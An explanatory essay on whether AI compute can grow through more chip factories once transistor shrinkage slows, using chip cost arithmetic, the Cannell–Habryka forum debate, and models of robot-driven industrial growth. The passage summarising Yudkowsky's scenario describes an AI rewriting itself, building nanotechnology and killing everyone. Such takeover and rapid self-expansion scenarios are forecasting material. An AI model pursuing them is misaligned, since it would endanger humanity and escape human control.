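# AI compute growth from more chip factories or from smaller transistors, and whether materials and energy limit it

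## More chips and better chips as sources of computing power

Compute is the computing power available for training and running artificial intelligence. Almost all of it comes from specialised chips, and the supply can grow if each chip does more arithmetic per second or if factories make more chips. For decades chipmakers relied mainly on making transistors smaller so that more of them fit on the same area of silicon, but this has become harder and more expensive. One side of a 2023 exchange about AI forecasting concluded that further growth must come from building more factories, that this takes too much material and energy to happen quickly, and that AI will therefore take a long time to get from human-level ability to far beyond it.

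### From silicon to a finished AI chip

A transistor is an electronic switch, and a processor is a very large number of transistors wired together. Processors are made in factories called fabs, which can cost billions of dollars and take several years to build.

Production begins with a wafer, a thin disc of extremely pure silicon, usually 300 millimetres across. In *How AI Chips Are Made*, Grunewald and Phenicie describe how the fab coats the wafer with a light-sensitive chemical and shines ultraviolet light through a patterned plate, the photomask. Developing the coating opens gaps in it, and the fab etches away material through those gaps before repeating the cycle for the next layer. A modern chip can have up to 100 layers, according to ASML's *How microchips are made*, and they must line up to within nanometres (billionths of a metre).

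Lithography machines use light to print the patterns on chips. Light with a shorter wavelength blurs less and so prints finer detail, as Works in Progress' *The world's most complex machine* explains. Fabs now use extreme-ultraviolet (EUV) light for the finest layers of leading-edge chips. Only the Dutch company ASML makes EUV machines.

Each generation of manufacturing technology is called a process node and has a name such as "5 nm" or "3 nm". The number once gave the size of the smallest feature on the chip, but it no longer measures anything physical, so it does not indicate the chip's density. Stanford Emerging Technology Review's *Semiconductors* (2026) describes it as a marketing device or a generational label.

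Machines cut each finished wafer into chip-sized pieces called dies. A wafer of large AI processors produces dozens of dies, but not all of them work. The share that work is called the yield. *AI Chip Components*, a dataset from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI hardware, puts the yield at 50 to 85% for advanced nodes, with lower yields for larger dies.

A working processor die still needs memory close by, or it will sit idle waiting for data. AI chips use high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which consists of stacks of memory dies beside the processor. Memory and processors are made by such different processes that they cannot share a piece of silicon, so a further step called advanced packaging joins them on a connecting layer called an interposer. The Taiwanese company TSMC, which makes nearly all leading AI chips, calls its version CoWoS (chip-on-wafer-on-substrate).

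The current Rubin processor from NVIDIA, the largest designer of AI chips, has two processor dies, each about as large as a lithography machine can print in one exposure. Together the dies have 336 billion transistors, and the same package holds up to 288 gigabytes of HBM.

### What adds compute and what makes it cheaper

The usual unit of chip performance is the FLOP/s, the number of floating-point operations (single additions or multiplications) that a chip performs each second. The compute that the industry adds in a year is then a product of three numbers:

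*compute added per year = wafers × good dies per wafer × FLOP/s per die*

This is true by definition, apart from dies lost in packaging. Epoch AI uses the same relation in reverse to infer how many wafers AI chips consume, dividing the number of chips by dies per wafer, die yield and packaging yield.

Suppose a wafer has room for 60 dies, 70% of them work, and each working die performs one petaFLOP/s (a million billion operations per second). Each wafer then provides 42 petaFLOP/s, and 10,000 wafers provide 420,000. Doubling either the number of wafers or the speed of each die doubles that total. Because the terms multiply, 20% more wafers and 30% faster dies give 56% more compute.

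Fab scale-up means building more fabs to produce more wafers with the same technology. Shrinkage lets designers either fit more transistors on a die of the same size, which raises FLOP/s per die, or make the same chip smaller, which raises the number of dies per wafer. Better yield and better chip design also add compute, separately from scale-up and shrinkage. AI can sometimes get more wafers without new fabs. Epoch AI estimates that the four leading US designers of AI chips used only about 10% of TSMC's advanced processor wafers in 2025, so AI could take a much larger share of existing output, leaving less for phones and laptops.

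The cost of a unit of compute follows from the same terms:

*cost per unit of compute = wafer cost ÷ (good dies per wafer × FLOP/s per die)*

The cost per transistor does not depend on the number of wafers made, and much of the disagreement about chip factories comes down to that. For example, if a new node multiplies transistor density by 1.8 and the price of a wafer by 1.5, each transistor costs 1.5 ÷ 1.8 = 0.83 times as much as before. That is about 17% less, so a fixed budget buys a fifth more transistors. Doubling the number of fabs at the same node doubles both output and total cost, so the cost per transistor stays the same.

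Building more chip factories lowers the cost per chip only if manufacturers learn from experience, for example by raising yields or equipping fabs more cheaply. This fall in unit cost as cumulative output grows is called a learning curve. *Transformative AI and Compute* describes hardware as first getting better and then getting cheaper, because companies can spread their research costs over longer production runs once designs stop changing so quickly. It also reports a 2020 estimate by the forecaster Ajeya Cotra of a possible 144-fold gain in compute per dollar over roughly twenty years. A factor of 3 came from transistors, 6 from designs better suited to AI, and 8 from longer product lives, scale and specialisation. Cotra thought the hardware forecast was probably the least informed part of her model, so the figures are not worth much as predictions, but they show that a forecast of falling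 costs need not rest mainly on smaller transistors.

Real node changes vary widely around the invented example. For TSMC's move from 7 to 5 nm, Angstronomics' *The Truth of TSMC 5nm* found company claims of density gains between 1.7 and 1.84 times. The cost model in CSET's *Analysts believe that a single TSMC 5nm wafer costs $17,000* has the wafer price rising from $9,346 to $16,988, which roughly cancels the gain. For the move from 5 to 3 nm, SemiAnalysis, a chip-industry research firm, gave a density gain of about 56% and a cost increase of about 35%. Taken literally, the node names would imply a density gain of 2.8 times. The 2 nm node is about 15% denser than 3 nm. Its rumoured wafer price is $30,000 in Tom's Hardware's *TSMC's 2nm process will reportedly get another price hike* but $22,000 to $24,000 according to PhoneArena, compared with roughly $20,000 for 3 nm.

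| Change of node | Density | Wafer price | Cost per transistor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illustrative example | × 1.8 | × 1.5 | −17% |
| 7 to 5 nm, CSET's prices | × 1.8 | × 1.8 | about level |
| 5 to 3 nm, SemiAnalysis | × 1.56 | × 1.35 | −13% |
| 3 to 2 nm, higher rumour | × 1.15 | × 1.5 | +30% |
| 3 to 2 nm, lower rumour | × 1.15 | × 1.1 to 1.2 | −4% to +4% |

Transistor density is known much better than wafer price here. With the same density gain from 5 to 3 nm but Epoch AI's central wafer prices for 2024 and 2025, $17,500 and $20,000, cost per transistor falls by 27%, twice the earlier figure. Claims about whether cost per transistor is still falling therefore depend on estimates of what TSMC charges its customers.

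The cost formula covers only the processor silicon. Epoch AI estimates that the four designers spent $52.1 billion on components in 2025, with 60% going to HBM and about 13% to processor wafers. A 17% saving on those wafers, with everything else in the package unchanged, would cut the component cost of an AI chip by little more than 2%. Component cost is also far below the selling price. Epoch AI estimates that the parts of an NVIDIA H200 cost $3,480, while its closely related predecessor, the H100, launched at around $34,000. The price of compute therefore depends on memory makers and NVIDIA's margins as well as on processor manufacturing.

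### Density, price-performance and total compute

People who argue about the end of Moore's law, the doubling of transistors per chip every couple of years, often confuse three quantities that can change independently. Transistor density is the number of transistors per unit area of silicon. Price-performance is the computing power a dollar buys, often written as FLOP/s per dollar. Total compute is the combined computing power of all installed chips.

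A chip's performance can rise without an increase in transistor density. NVIDIA's Blackwell Ultra has the same 208 billion transistors as the Blackwell chip before it, and TSMC makes both on the same process. NVIDIA rates Blackwell Ultra at 15 petaFLOP/s in a four-bit number format, while SiliconANGLE's *Nvidia debuts Rubin chip with 336B transistors and 50 petaflops* (2026) gives Blackwell up to 10. Rubin reaches 50 in the same format, five times Blackwell's figure, with 1.6 times as many transistors. These are peak ratings for running models, and real workloads will often gain less.

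Even a large increase in a chip's transistor count may owe little to smaller transistors. Tirumala and Wong (2024), two NVIDIA engineers, report that Hopper, the generation before Blackwell, has 80 billion transistors on 814 square millimetres, while Blackwell has 208 billion on just over 1,600. That is 2.6 times the transistors on about twice the silicon. Density rose by a factor of roughly 1.3, and the rest of the increase came from putting a second die in the package, which uses more of a wafer for every chip.

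Price-performance also follows its own trend. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026) compares NVIDIA's P100 of 2016 with the H100 of 2022. The H100 cost six times as much but delivered seventeen times as much computation per dollar. Part of such gains comes from using shorter, less precise numbers, since halving the number of bits roughly doubles a chip's speed. This method is nearly exhausted, because common AI formats have already gone from 32 bits to 8 or 4. By contrast, the step from 7 to 5 nm in the table packed transistors much more tightly but, on CSET's prices, made them no cheaper.

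Total compute can keep growing even if the other two stop improving, as long as someone pays for more wafers. If transistors stop shrinking, that therefore doesn't by itself end growth in compute, but it does change the cost of that growth.

### Takeoff speed, and limits of stock and flow

Takeoff speed is how quickly AI goes from roughly human-level ability to far beyond it. Planned Obsolescence's *Not all short timelines are created equal* traces this definition to the philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* and reasonably objects that both the start and end points are vague. Tom Davidson's model for the grantmaker Open Philanthropy measures an earlier period, from AI that could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks, weighted by economic value, to AI that could automate all of them. In that model, the "effective compute" behind the largest training run is the product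 of software quality, FLOP per dollar and dollars spent, so the growth rates of the three add up.

Forecasters care whether hardware growth comes mainly from more chips or better ones because better chips provide more compute per dollar, whereas making more of the same chips requires spending, materials and power to rise in step with output. If the gains from better chips are mostly over, takeoff could take years rather than months, unless software improvements can sustain a faster pace without much new hardware.

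Whether materials or power would limit growth depends on the kind of shortage. A stock limit is how much of a resource exists, and a flow limit is how much of it suppliers can deliver in a year. *On Borrowed Time?* (Tilton, 2019) illustrates how far apart the two can be. At the rate of consumption it uses, the copper in the Earth's crust would last 120 million years and the iron 2.5 billion. Exponential growth shortens these spans sharply. If copper use doubled every year, 120 million years' worth would be gone in about 27. But Tilton's main point is that nobody would mine the last tonne, because costs would rise first and gradually end demand, unless better mining technology kept them down.

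Limits on the rate of production take effect much sooner than limits on the planet's stock of materials, and they shift from one component to another. Epoch AI estimates that around the turn of 2025 the four big AI chip designers were using 98 to 99% of TSMC's CoWoS packaging capacity. TSMC nearly doubled that capacity within the year, and the designers' share fell to about 85%. The shortage then shifted to high-bandwidth memory (HBM), where they were taking 97% of world supply by the last quarter. In May 2026 the think tank CNAS (2026) quoted TSMC's chief executive, C. C. Wei, as saying, "The bottleneck is TSMC's wafer supply, not the power consumption." None of these shortages came from a lack of silicon or copper on the planet, and each lasts as long as it takes to build the next plant.

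## The case that growth by building fabs is slow

The argument that compute can grow only slowly once transistors stop shrinking comes from a comment by Jacob Cannell on LessWrong, an online forum where people debate the risks of AI. He made it under his April 2023 post, *Contra Yudkowsky on AI Doom*, in reply to Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum. Cannell's start-up, vast.ai, operates a market in computing power, so he knows the trade in graphics processors (GPUs, the chips that do most AI work) first-hand.

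Computing power per dollar has risen by many orders of magnitude (OOM, factors of ten). Cannell attributed this to shrinking transistors, not to using ever more of the Earth's resources to make fabs and chips. Cannell wrote that growth through more fabs and chips would be "very slow", and so "absolutely in line with the smooth slow non foomy takeoff scenarios". "Foom" is the forum's word for a sudden explosion in an AI's abilities. Most of the support for this argument comes from Cannell's other comments in the same thread.

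### The takeoff Cannell was arguing against

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has written about the dangers of AI for decades, expects it to cause human extinction. In Cannell's summary of this view, a team builds an AI of roughly human ability, which then rewrites its own code. Each version is better at this than the last, and efficiency rises by many orders of magnitude. The AI then develops nanotechnology, machines that assemble matter at the molecular scale, and kills everyone "within a matter of days or even hours".

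Cannell saw three possible sources of such a large gain: better software on existing hardware, much better hardware from existing chip factories, or an entirely new way of making hardware, such as nanotechnology. The claim about fabs doesn't apply to software or nanotechnology, which Cannell argued against separately. Cannell argued that the brain already learns efficiently, so an AI built on similar principles would gain little from rewriting itself. He also argued that living cells already work close to the minimum energy that physics allows, which leaves nanotechnology little room to do better.

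The two sides disagreed less than the tone of the thread suggests about whether new hardware could be built within weeks. Habryka accepted that nobody can do this without nanotechnology, and added that anyone who had nanotechnology could build new factories in a few weeks too. Cannell did not think that buying more GPUs was a key part of Yudkowsky's scenario, because it is "far far too slow to provide even one OOM upgrade". If both are right, a takeoff within days never relied on new fabs, so their slowness does not count against it. It matters much more for a takeoff that lasts a few years, which leaves time to build some factories but perhaps not enough.

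Habryka also thought that Cannell had described Yudkowsky's position too narrowly. According to Habryka, Yudkowsky holds that the world will not spend many decades with AI only slightly smarter than people, because both algorithms and hardware offer ways to improve it. That claim is much weaker than "days or even hours", and even fairly slow growth in chip production might make it true.

The word "slow" can mislead here. Yudkowsky and the AI researcher Paul Christiano argued over it in 2021, when Yudkowsky responded to an essay by Christiano that has a section headed "Slower takeoff means faster progress". Christiano's idea was that in a gradual takeoff, weaker AI is already changing the world a great deal before the strongest AI arrives. Even a "slow" takeoff can be quick. In Tom Davidson's model, according to *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds*, AI goes from 20% automation to full automation in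 about three years and becomes significantly superhuman within another year. A takeoff like that is entirely possible even if hardware cannot multiply within weeks.

A slow takeoff may still be dangerous. Cannell put the chance of doom at perhaps 5 to 10% and expected AIs to become much smarter than humans, mainly by running faster on much more power. The worry with a slow takeoff was that AI would gradually outcompete people economically.

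### The premises and what they need

| Step in the argument | Section that tests it |
|---|---|
| The gains in FLOP per dollar came from shrinkage | Did past cost reductions come from shrinking transistors? |
| Shrinkage is near its end | The same section, and Does energy limit compute when efficiency stops improving? |
| What remains is using more resources for fabs and chips | How much of today's AI compute growth comes from more chips? |
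| Growing that way is very slow | How fast can fabs and their machines be multiplied?; Do raw materials limit chip production? |
| Takeoff is therefore smooth and slow | What slower hardware growth would do to takeoff speed |

Habryka had argued that chip buyers care about FLOP per dollar, and that packing transistors more densely has just been the best way to get it. Cannell accepted this ("Sure") and answered with the historical claim about shrinkage. That claim supports the conclusion only if shrinkage accounts for most of the past gain measured in orders of magnitude, because separate improvements multiply. Suppose compute per dollar rose 1,000-fold, with a factor of 100 from smaller transistors and 10 from better design. Without shrinkage, growth would fall to a third of its old pace, and a doubling that used to take two years would take six. If design had supplied the 100 and shrinkage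 the 10, the doubling would take only three years, a slowdown few people would call the end of progress.

In a later comment in *All of jacob_cannell's Comments + Replies*, Cannell again attributes the explosive growth in demand for AI mainly to Moore's law lowering the cost per FLOP. Cannell calls this a case of Jevons paradox, in which making something cheaper to use raises the total amount that people consume. If that is right, once transistors stop shrinking, each extra unit of compute will stop getting cheaper, and customers will lose the price drops that persuaded them to buy more.

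Cannell had several reasons for thinking that shrinkage was nearly over. NVIDIA's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had declared Moore's law dead, though he had an interest in saying so, since the idea that chips can no longer get cheaper helps a company that raises its prices. Cannell drew the same conclusion from TSMC's public plans and from industry research and gossip. He also thought miniaturisation had to run out at some point, because features were approaching the smallest workable size and each new generation of leading-edge fabs cost more. Habryka pointed to studies from 2020 and 2022 in which GPU computing was still getting steadily cheaper. Cannell replied that clock speeds, the number of cycles a chip runs through each second, had also risen steadily until they suddenly stopped. For years smaller transistors had used proportionately less power, a pattern known as Dennard scaling,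 so chips could run faster without getting hotter. Clock speeds levelled off when that pattern broke down. The comparison doesn't prove that prices will level off too, but it is a good reason to check what drives a trend before extending it.

Smaller transistors could contribute to the takeoff if AI reaches human level before shrinkage ends. Cannell estimated that transistor density could still increase by 10 to 100 times, but that the energy each transistor needs to switch could fall by much less. If density doubles every two to three years, shrinkage would continue for about 7 to 20 more years. Cannell expected heat to be an obstacle, because very dense chips must either leave some transistors switched off or use complex and expensive cooling.

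The argument that only new fabs can drive growth once transistors stop shrinking assumes that nothing else can make chips much better or cheaper. Cannell considered the main technical alternatives. Cannell thought designers could still gain something from less precise arithmetic, but few such tricks were left. Neuromorphic chips, which imitate the brain's circuits, would be much harder to develop for comparatively small gains. Reversible computing, which avoids the energy cost of erasing information, looked almost impossibly difficult, and quantum computing was very far off. Cannell did not discuss learning curves here, though they could also lower costs.

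Cannell also did not account for AI taking a larger share of the wafers that existing fabs already produce, though some of Cannell's own figures imply that this matters a lot. Habryka had suggested that a superintelligent AI could simply "make a brain the size of a factory", perhaps using the output of a whole power plant. In 2023, Cannell estimated that a typical one-gigawatt plant could in theory power about a million GPUs, while NVIDIA was making fewer than 100,000 high-end GPUs a year. The data centre would cost over $100 billion, and NVIDIA would have to grow about tenfold and TSMC perhaps twofold to supply it. Cannell meant this to show that the idea was unrealistic. But if making ten times as many AI chips requires TSMC only to double, most of the first OOM comes from existing capacity and needs relatively few new fabs. The premise is much stronger for the next OOM, once AI already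 uses most of the available wafers.

Cannell's least defended claim is that building fabs is "very slow." The best case for it is that, with technology fixed, a thousand times the compute takes a thousand times the wafers and power, and every fab takes years to build. Habryka replied that the Earth has enough energy and materials for 10 to 20 orders of magnitude more computing, but growth could still be slow if there is a limit on how fast anyone can put them to use. The claim also depends on AI and robots not speeding up fab construction very much, and Cannell gave no argument for that in the exchange.

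Whether building fabs counts as slow also depends on how much compute a takeoff requires. Cannell supposed that matching one human brain takes about 10 GPUs and 10 kilowatts, and that a superintelligence able to overpower humanity would need the equivalent of 10 billion brains, or 100 billion GPUs and 100 terawatts. Cannell called this impossible in the near term. If manufacturers started at 100,000 GPUs a year and doubled output every year, they would need about 20 years to make 100 billion. One reply said the requirement was at least five orders of magnitude too high and that even 10 million brains would probably be enough. At the same rate of growth, manufacturers could make the GPUs for 10 million brains in about ten years. They could make enough for 100,000 brains, which is five orders of magnitude below Cannell's figure, in three and a half. Cannell conceded that taking over the world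 would probably need fewer than 10 billion brains, and that the figure was closer to an estimate of the intellectual work needed to invent a far better kind of computer.

Cannell agreed that energy is not an especially tight constraint on the first human-level AI, but thought it would be one for a superintelligence.

Slow hardware growth implies a slow takeoff only if software improvements alone cannot cause a fast one. Cannell thinks that progress in deep learning is smooth because it comes mostly from hardware and from many small innovations that depend on compute. But Cannell wrote in the thread that, without nanotechnology, the main crux for a fast takeoff is how much room for improvement remains in software and scaling laws (the relations between an AI's ability and the compute used to train it).

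### The bet and Cannell's concession

Habryka doubted that price-performance was about to stall and offered Cannell a $1,000 bet at even odds. Habryka first proposed betting that the cost of computing would keep halving every two to three years, but a fast AI takeoff that made computing cheaper even faster would then have counted as a loss. Habryka therefore changed the terms to any rate faster than a halving every three years, for the next six years. The revised bet required FLOP per dollar to rise more than fourfold by the spring of 2029.

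Cannell was open to the bet but first wanted to define a FLOP, agree on which products counted, and settle how to measure prices, preferably with a standard rental price that included the cost of power. These requests were reasonable because each could decide the result. The seventeenfold gain in computation per dollar from NVIDIA's P100 to its H100 is more than four times what Habryka needed over the same number of years, but it would shrink if the bet required the same number format for both chips. Rental prices rise when GPUs are scarce, even if the chips have improved. Including power would have helped Cannell, since the power consumption of GPUs was roughly doubling with each generation and, in Cannell's view, could soon make up most of the cost of running them.

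They never made the bet. When another reader later asked about it, Cannell explained that the original post and comment were about Moore's law, meaning transistor density in mass-produced chips, not FLOP per dollar. Cannell expected "some continued progress in flops/$" from better circuits even after Moore's law ends. This explanation doesn't quite match the original comment, which made its claim directly about FLOP per dollar.

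Cannell added that, on a narrow definition, taking the bet would probably have been the right choice. NVIDIA's H100 offered almost no improvement in FLOP per dollar over the A100, because its price rose about as much as its performance. Cannell remembered the H100 as launching just after Habryka's offer, but it dates from 2022, so it arguably belongs to the bet's starting point rather than its outcome.

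The concession weakens the claim that only more fabs and chips remain, since better circuits can also add compute without using more wafers. How much it weakens the claim depends on how fast "some" progress is. If compute per dollar doubles only once a decade, nearly all growth over a takeoff of a few years must still come from making more chips. At Habryka's rate of a doubling every three years, better chips would supply a noticeable part of that growth, and the number of fabs would not have to grow as quickly.

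## The case that chip production can grow far and fast

In the thread under *Contra Yudkowsky on AI Doom*, Habryka told Cannell that the Earth's surface has "easily 10-20 OOMs of energy and materials" left for computing hardware. If he is right, compute can grow enormously without denser transistors. An earlier comment put the room for improvement without higher density at 10 to 30 orders of magnitude. Habryka gave no calculation for either range.

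On this view, more hardware can make up for limits on efficiency. Cannell argued that the brain gets nearly as much computation out of its energy as physics allows. Other readers replied that this limits what one brain can do, but not what many can do together. One noted that ten people use more energy than one person but can also do more thinking. Another said that a bird may burn fewer calories per mile than a jet, but the jet is faster and carries passengers.

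Habryka's range looks too high for energy alone. In *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion*, Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025) estimate that chip production could grow by about 5 OOMs using only power from Earth, and by another 9 if solar collectors in space captured all the Sun's energy. Only the total of 14, which depends on the space collectors, falls within Habryka's range. *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* also estimates that chips could become about a million times more energy-efficient, which would raise the Earth-based total to 11 OOMs, but that gain would have to come from better chips, the source of growth Cannell thought was running out. Still, 5 OOMs is a factor of 100,000, or about 17 doublings. If that much growth is possible, the dispute is mainly about how long each doubling takes.

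### The chip production loop

Davidson and colleagues at Forethought, a research group that studies the effects of advanced AI, expect fast growth because of a feedback they call the chip production loop. In this loop, robots mine and transport the raw materials, then build and run the fabs. The new chips train and run more AI, which designs better robots, and the larger robot workforce builds more fabs. Two other loops, in which AI writes better AI software or designs better chips, need no extra factories. The chip production loop relies on fab scale-up, the route to growth that Cannell called "very slow", but without human workers.

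Davidson and colleagues think the chip production loop has about an 80% chance of producing accelerating progress by itself, meaning that each step up in AI ability takes less time than the one before. They give the software loop 50%, the chip technology loop 65%, and all three together 90%. They call these numbers very rough, and the estimates leave out regulation, war and anything else people might do to slow progress.

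They agree with Cannell more than the 80% suggests. They expect chip production to be the last of the three loops that AI automates, because it involves so many kinds of physical work and robotics has advanced relatively slowly. It also has the longest delays, since a new fab takes years to build, while a new AI model takes about three months to train. They consider a takeoff within minutes, hours or days very unlikely. In their most gradual scenario, AI progress starts no faster than it was between 2020 and 2024 and only later reaches doubling times of months. Cannell could accept nearly all of this, but they disagree about what happens once robots have built the first fabs and can start on the next.

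### When doubling the inputs doubles the output

The 80% figure rests on the argument that twice as many robots can build twice as many robots, so doubling the inputs doubles the output. If the robots also get better at their work, output more than doubles.

A companion note by Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025), *Once AI Research is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?*, explains why growth speeds up only if doubling the machinery more than doubles output. For example, if 200 units of machinery produce 20 units of output a year and the owners reinvest 2, the machinery grows by 1% a year. Once there are 400 units, the owners must add 4 a year to keep growing at 1%, so if they reinvest the same share, output has to double too. Growth speeds up if output more than doubles and slows down if it less than doubles.

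Some growth models use the letter *r* for the number of times output doubles when cumulative input doubles. Treating the stock of robots and machines as the input, and assuming that output is proportional to that stock raised to the power *r*, gives

*growth rate = c × stock^(r − 1)*

where *c* depends on how productive the machines are and how much of their output the owners reinvest. When *r* is 1, the stock drops out and growth is steadily exponential.

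Small departures of *r* from 1 greatly change how long it takes the stock to grow 100,000-fold. Suppose the stock takes one year to double at first. If *r* is exactly 1, 100,000-fold growth takes about 17 years. If *r* is 1.2, it takes six and a half years, and if *r* is 0.8, it takes 65. People who call this growth slow and people who call it explosive may therefore disagree only about whether doubling the machines slightly more than doubles output or slightly less.

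Scarce natural resources could push *r* below 1, because each extra tonne of metal may take more work to extract than the last. Davidson and colleagues answer that innovation has more than made up for scarcity in the past. They accept that this must end once the materials are used up, but expect a lot of growth before then. The historical record is reassuring, but it comes from much slower growth. In an economy growing at 3% a year, miners and engineers have about 23 years to find substitutes before output doubles. If the loop doubled every year, AI would have to speed up their research enough to do this in one year.

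The human population is the best historical example of such a loop. More people could farm more land, and they thought of better ways to farm it. The doubling from 200 million took about 1,100 years, while the doubling to 6.4 billion took 40. Growth has slowed since, because richer families did not turn their extra income into more children. A loop keeps running only if people keep turning its output into new inputs, and with chips they would have a strong motive to do so. 80,000 Hours' *How AI-driven feedback loops could make things very crazy, very fast* gives the example of a chip that costs $2 an hour to run, does the work of a professional and earns $20 or even $200 an hour. At such returns, investors would put trillions of dollars into making more chips.

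### What one missing input does

Doubling the number of robots doubles chip output only if everything else needed to make chips can double too. That includes the fabs, their EUV machines, the tools that make the parts for those machines, and the mines and power stations that supply them all.

Suppose every fab needs a team of technicians whom no robot can replace, and the world has enough of these teams for three times as many fabs. Chip output can then triple but grow no further, no matter how many robots there are. The limit is much weaker if other inputs can partly substitute for the technicians. Economists often model this with a formula called Cobb-Douglas, in which each input keeps a fixed share of total cost. If the input that can't grow has a 5% share, doubling everything else still multiplies output by 1.93, and slightly better robots would bring that to a full doubling. World Commerce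 Review's *Supercharging AI into explosive growth* uses this formula and acknowledges that it rules out true bottlenecks by assumption. With bottlenecks, growth from AI trails off unless automation spreads to new tasks fast enough. A leading-edge fab is closer to the case with a true bottleneck, because extra robots can't print the finest layers without a lithography machine.

The missing input might also be human work, but *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (Binder, 2026) has a good reply to this. If people must still do one task in 20, the workers whom robots replace in the other 19 can move to that task, and output can grow 20-fold before labour runs short. Damon Binder, a researcher at the grantmaker Coefficient Giving, expects AI to learn the last tasks by then. This reply relies on people being able to retrain, so it doesn't extend to specialised equipment such as EUV machines,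 which no other industry has to spare. The only machines that could be switched over are those that now make chips for phones and laptops.

Robots could eventually build EUV machines too, though slowly. *Why AGI May Not Significantly Accelerate Chip Manufacturing* considers AI that does all the engineering in a fab 100 to 1,000 times faster but has no humanoid robots. In that case, ASML's output of about 65 EUV machines a year would still limit production, as would its specialised suppliers. In *Scaling Limits to AI Chip Production*, Negele, Heim and Ruschhaupt find that a shortage of skilled people will probably keep the world's cumulative compute below 10^36 FLOP until 2034, though they still think a significant expansion is plausible. Both papers give good reasons to expect slow growth until robots can do skilled physical work, but they are much weaker evidence about growth afterwards,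 because robots would then replace the workers who are in short supply.

It should be possible to tell in advance if the chip industry is getting close to reproducing itself without people. *Tracking the economic singularity*, from the Stanford Digital Economy Lab, proposes measuring how much of each dollar spent on a product ultimately goes to owners of capital rather than to workers, across the whole supply chain. The closer that share gets to 100% for chips, the closer the industry is to that point.

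### How fast a whole economy can copy itself

A reader of Forethought's *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* (2025) suggested that the loop would look less like automating chip plants and more like using AI labour to enlarge the whole economy, because the chips eventually need more energy. Forethought agreed. The essay's ceiling of 5 orders of magnitude already implies this, since AI could gain about 2 of them by taking a larger share of the world's electricity, but the rest would require far more generation.

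That makes the economy's own rate of reproduction worth knowing, and Binder has estimated it in a series of articles, *The AI Industrial Explosion* (2026). The US government publishes input-output tables, which record what every industry buys from every other, and companion tables of the equipment and buildings each industry owns. If people consume nothing and labour is free, output has only three uses: as ingredients for other products, as replacements for worn-out capital, and as new capital. In symbols,

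*x = Ax + Dx + gBx*

Here *x* lists the output of each industry, and *A*, *D* and *B* list the ingredients, replacements and capital needed per dollar of output. Binder solves for *g*, the fastest rate at which all the industries can grow together. In a simple case, a single industry needs a dollar of capital to produce a dollar of output a year. If ingredients and replacements use up 40 cents of that output, the other 60 cents adds to the capital, which then doubles in a little over a year. The real tables, with 398 industries, give almost the same doubling time.

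| Assumptions | Doubling time |
|---|---|
| Free labour, plants run as they do now | 1.1 years |
| Robots at $30,000 each, plus compute to control them | 1.2 years |
| Robots and compute ten times as costly | 2.1 years |
| Plants run around the clock, with costlier mining and energy and delays in construction | 1.2 years |
| The same, with part of the output consumed | 2.2 years |

These estimates all assume current production methods, so new inventions would shorten the times. *The AI Industrial Explosion* estimates four to eight months with methods better suited to robots. A tenfold increase in the cost of AI labour nearly doubles the time in the table, though Binder's shorter article dismisses such an increase as insignificant.

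In the calculation, growth also stays fast despite long construction times, which are one of the better arguments for slow growth because every fab takes years to build. In *The AI Industrial Explosion*, a two-year delay before new buildings come into use lengthens the doubling time from about 10 months to 17. The economy still doubles in less time than it takes to finish a building, because builders start the next, larger batch of projects before the first is complete.

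Growth would be slower at first because the economy would have to make more of the machines that make machines. Machinery is about 1% of US output today and would be 17% in an economy growing as fast as possible. *The AI Industrial Explosion* projects that energy output would double about four years after full automation, and again roughly two years later.

The estimate is less reliable for chips. In the comments on *The AI Industrial Explosion*, one reader thought that leading-edge chips could well be the main bottleneck, and another suspected that EUV lithography would be hard to scale up quickly even if older types of chip were not. Binder replied that chips are a small part of the capital an automated economy needs, but admitted that the data might not show a bottleneck within a larger sector. This is quite likely, because Binder's equipment figures cover only about 70 broad industries.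 The model therefore gives chip fabs the same capital per dollar of output as the rest of electronics manufacturing, although a fab needs far more than a plant that assembles computers.

This would hardly change the result for the whole economy if chips really are a small part of it, but chip production itself could grow much more slowly. Binder's own framework explains this through a sector's payback time, which is how long its capital takes to produce enough to replace itself, including everything its suppliers need. *The AI Industrial Explosion* uses each sector's payback time to set an upper bound on the growth of the whole, so one slow but essential industry can limit how fast all the others grow.

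### From AI-directed workers to fruit flies

Growth could speed up before robots are ready. Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* describes a first stage, of three, in which AI directs human labour. An AI might tell a worker what to do next through a headset and organise the factory around that worker. The paper estimates that this could raise physical output tenfold within a few years. It multiplies a factor of 2 from better individual work, 3 from better-run organisations and 2 from more people doing manual jobs, then rounds down. Fabs would benefit less than most workplaces, because they already run day and night and their output depends more on the pace of their machines than on that of their staff. They would gain most from AI that trains new technicians quickly.

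In the second stage, robots replace the human workers and the factories copy themselves about once a year. One estimate of this rate uses data from US manufacturing, which in 2022 produced value equal to about half that of its physical capital. That implies a doubling time of two years, which better management by AI could shorten to one year or less. Binder was one of two people who suggested this method to Forethought, so the agreement with Binder's result is not independent confirmation.

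Forethought then expects robots to become cheaper as more are built, so that their growth rate doubles after every one to five doublings in their number. This corresponds to an *r* between 1.2 and 2 in the formula above. The range comes from learning curves in other industries, because reliable data on robots don't exist.

The third stage is nanotechnology, with very small machines whose numbers double in days or weeks. The evidence that such fast doubling is possible comes from biology. Davidson and colleagues note that a fruit fly grows from egg to adult in seven days at 29°C and that a female can lay up to 100 eggs a day. Two flies could therefore become about 200 in eight days, a doubling time of little more than a day. Each new fly has a brain, so a kind of computing hardware can already double in days. Rat populations, a more cautious comparison, take about six weeks to double.

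Cannell's view that living cells already work near the limits of energy efficiency doesn't undermine this argument, which only requires machines to multiply as fast as animals do. Davidson and colleagues concede a weakness in the argument, which is that a fly's brain is not a general-purpose computer. Nobody can load new software onto it, and hardware flexible enough to run any program may take longer to make. But they also doubt that evolution has found the fastest way to reproduce computing power, so machines might multiply faster than flies. Another problem is that flies multiply this fast only while someone supplies their food, whereas a robot economy has to make its own inputs from ore and sunlight.

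Epoch AI's *The missing half of AI futurism debates* (2026) accepts that the flies prove physical things can double very quickly, but considers them weak evidence about AI. It calls for detailed engineering studies of particular technologies, with explicit assumptions about what the AI can do. Epoch AI could think of only one public example, which covers the power supply but not the fabs. It is Binder's design for a minimal solar power system that robots could double within weeks.

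## Did past cost reductions come from shrinking transistors?

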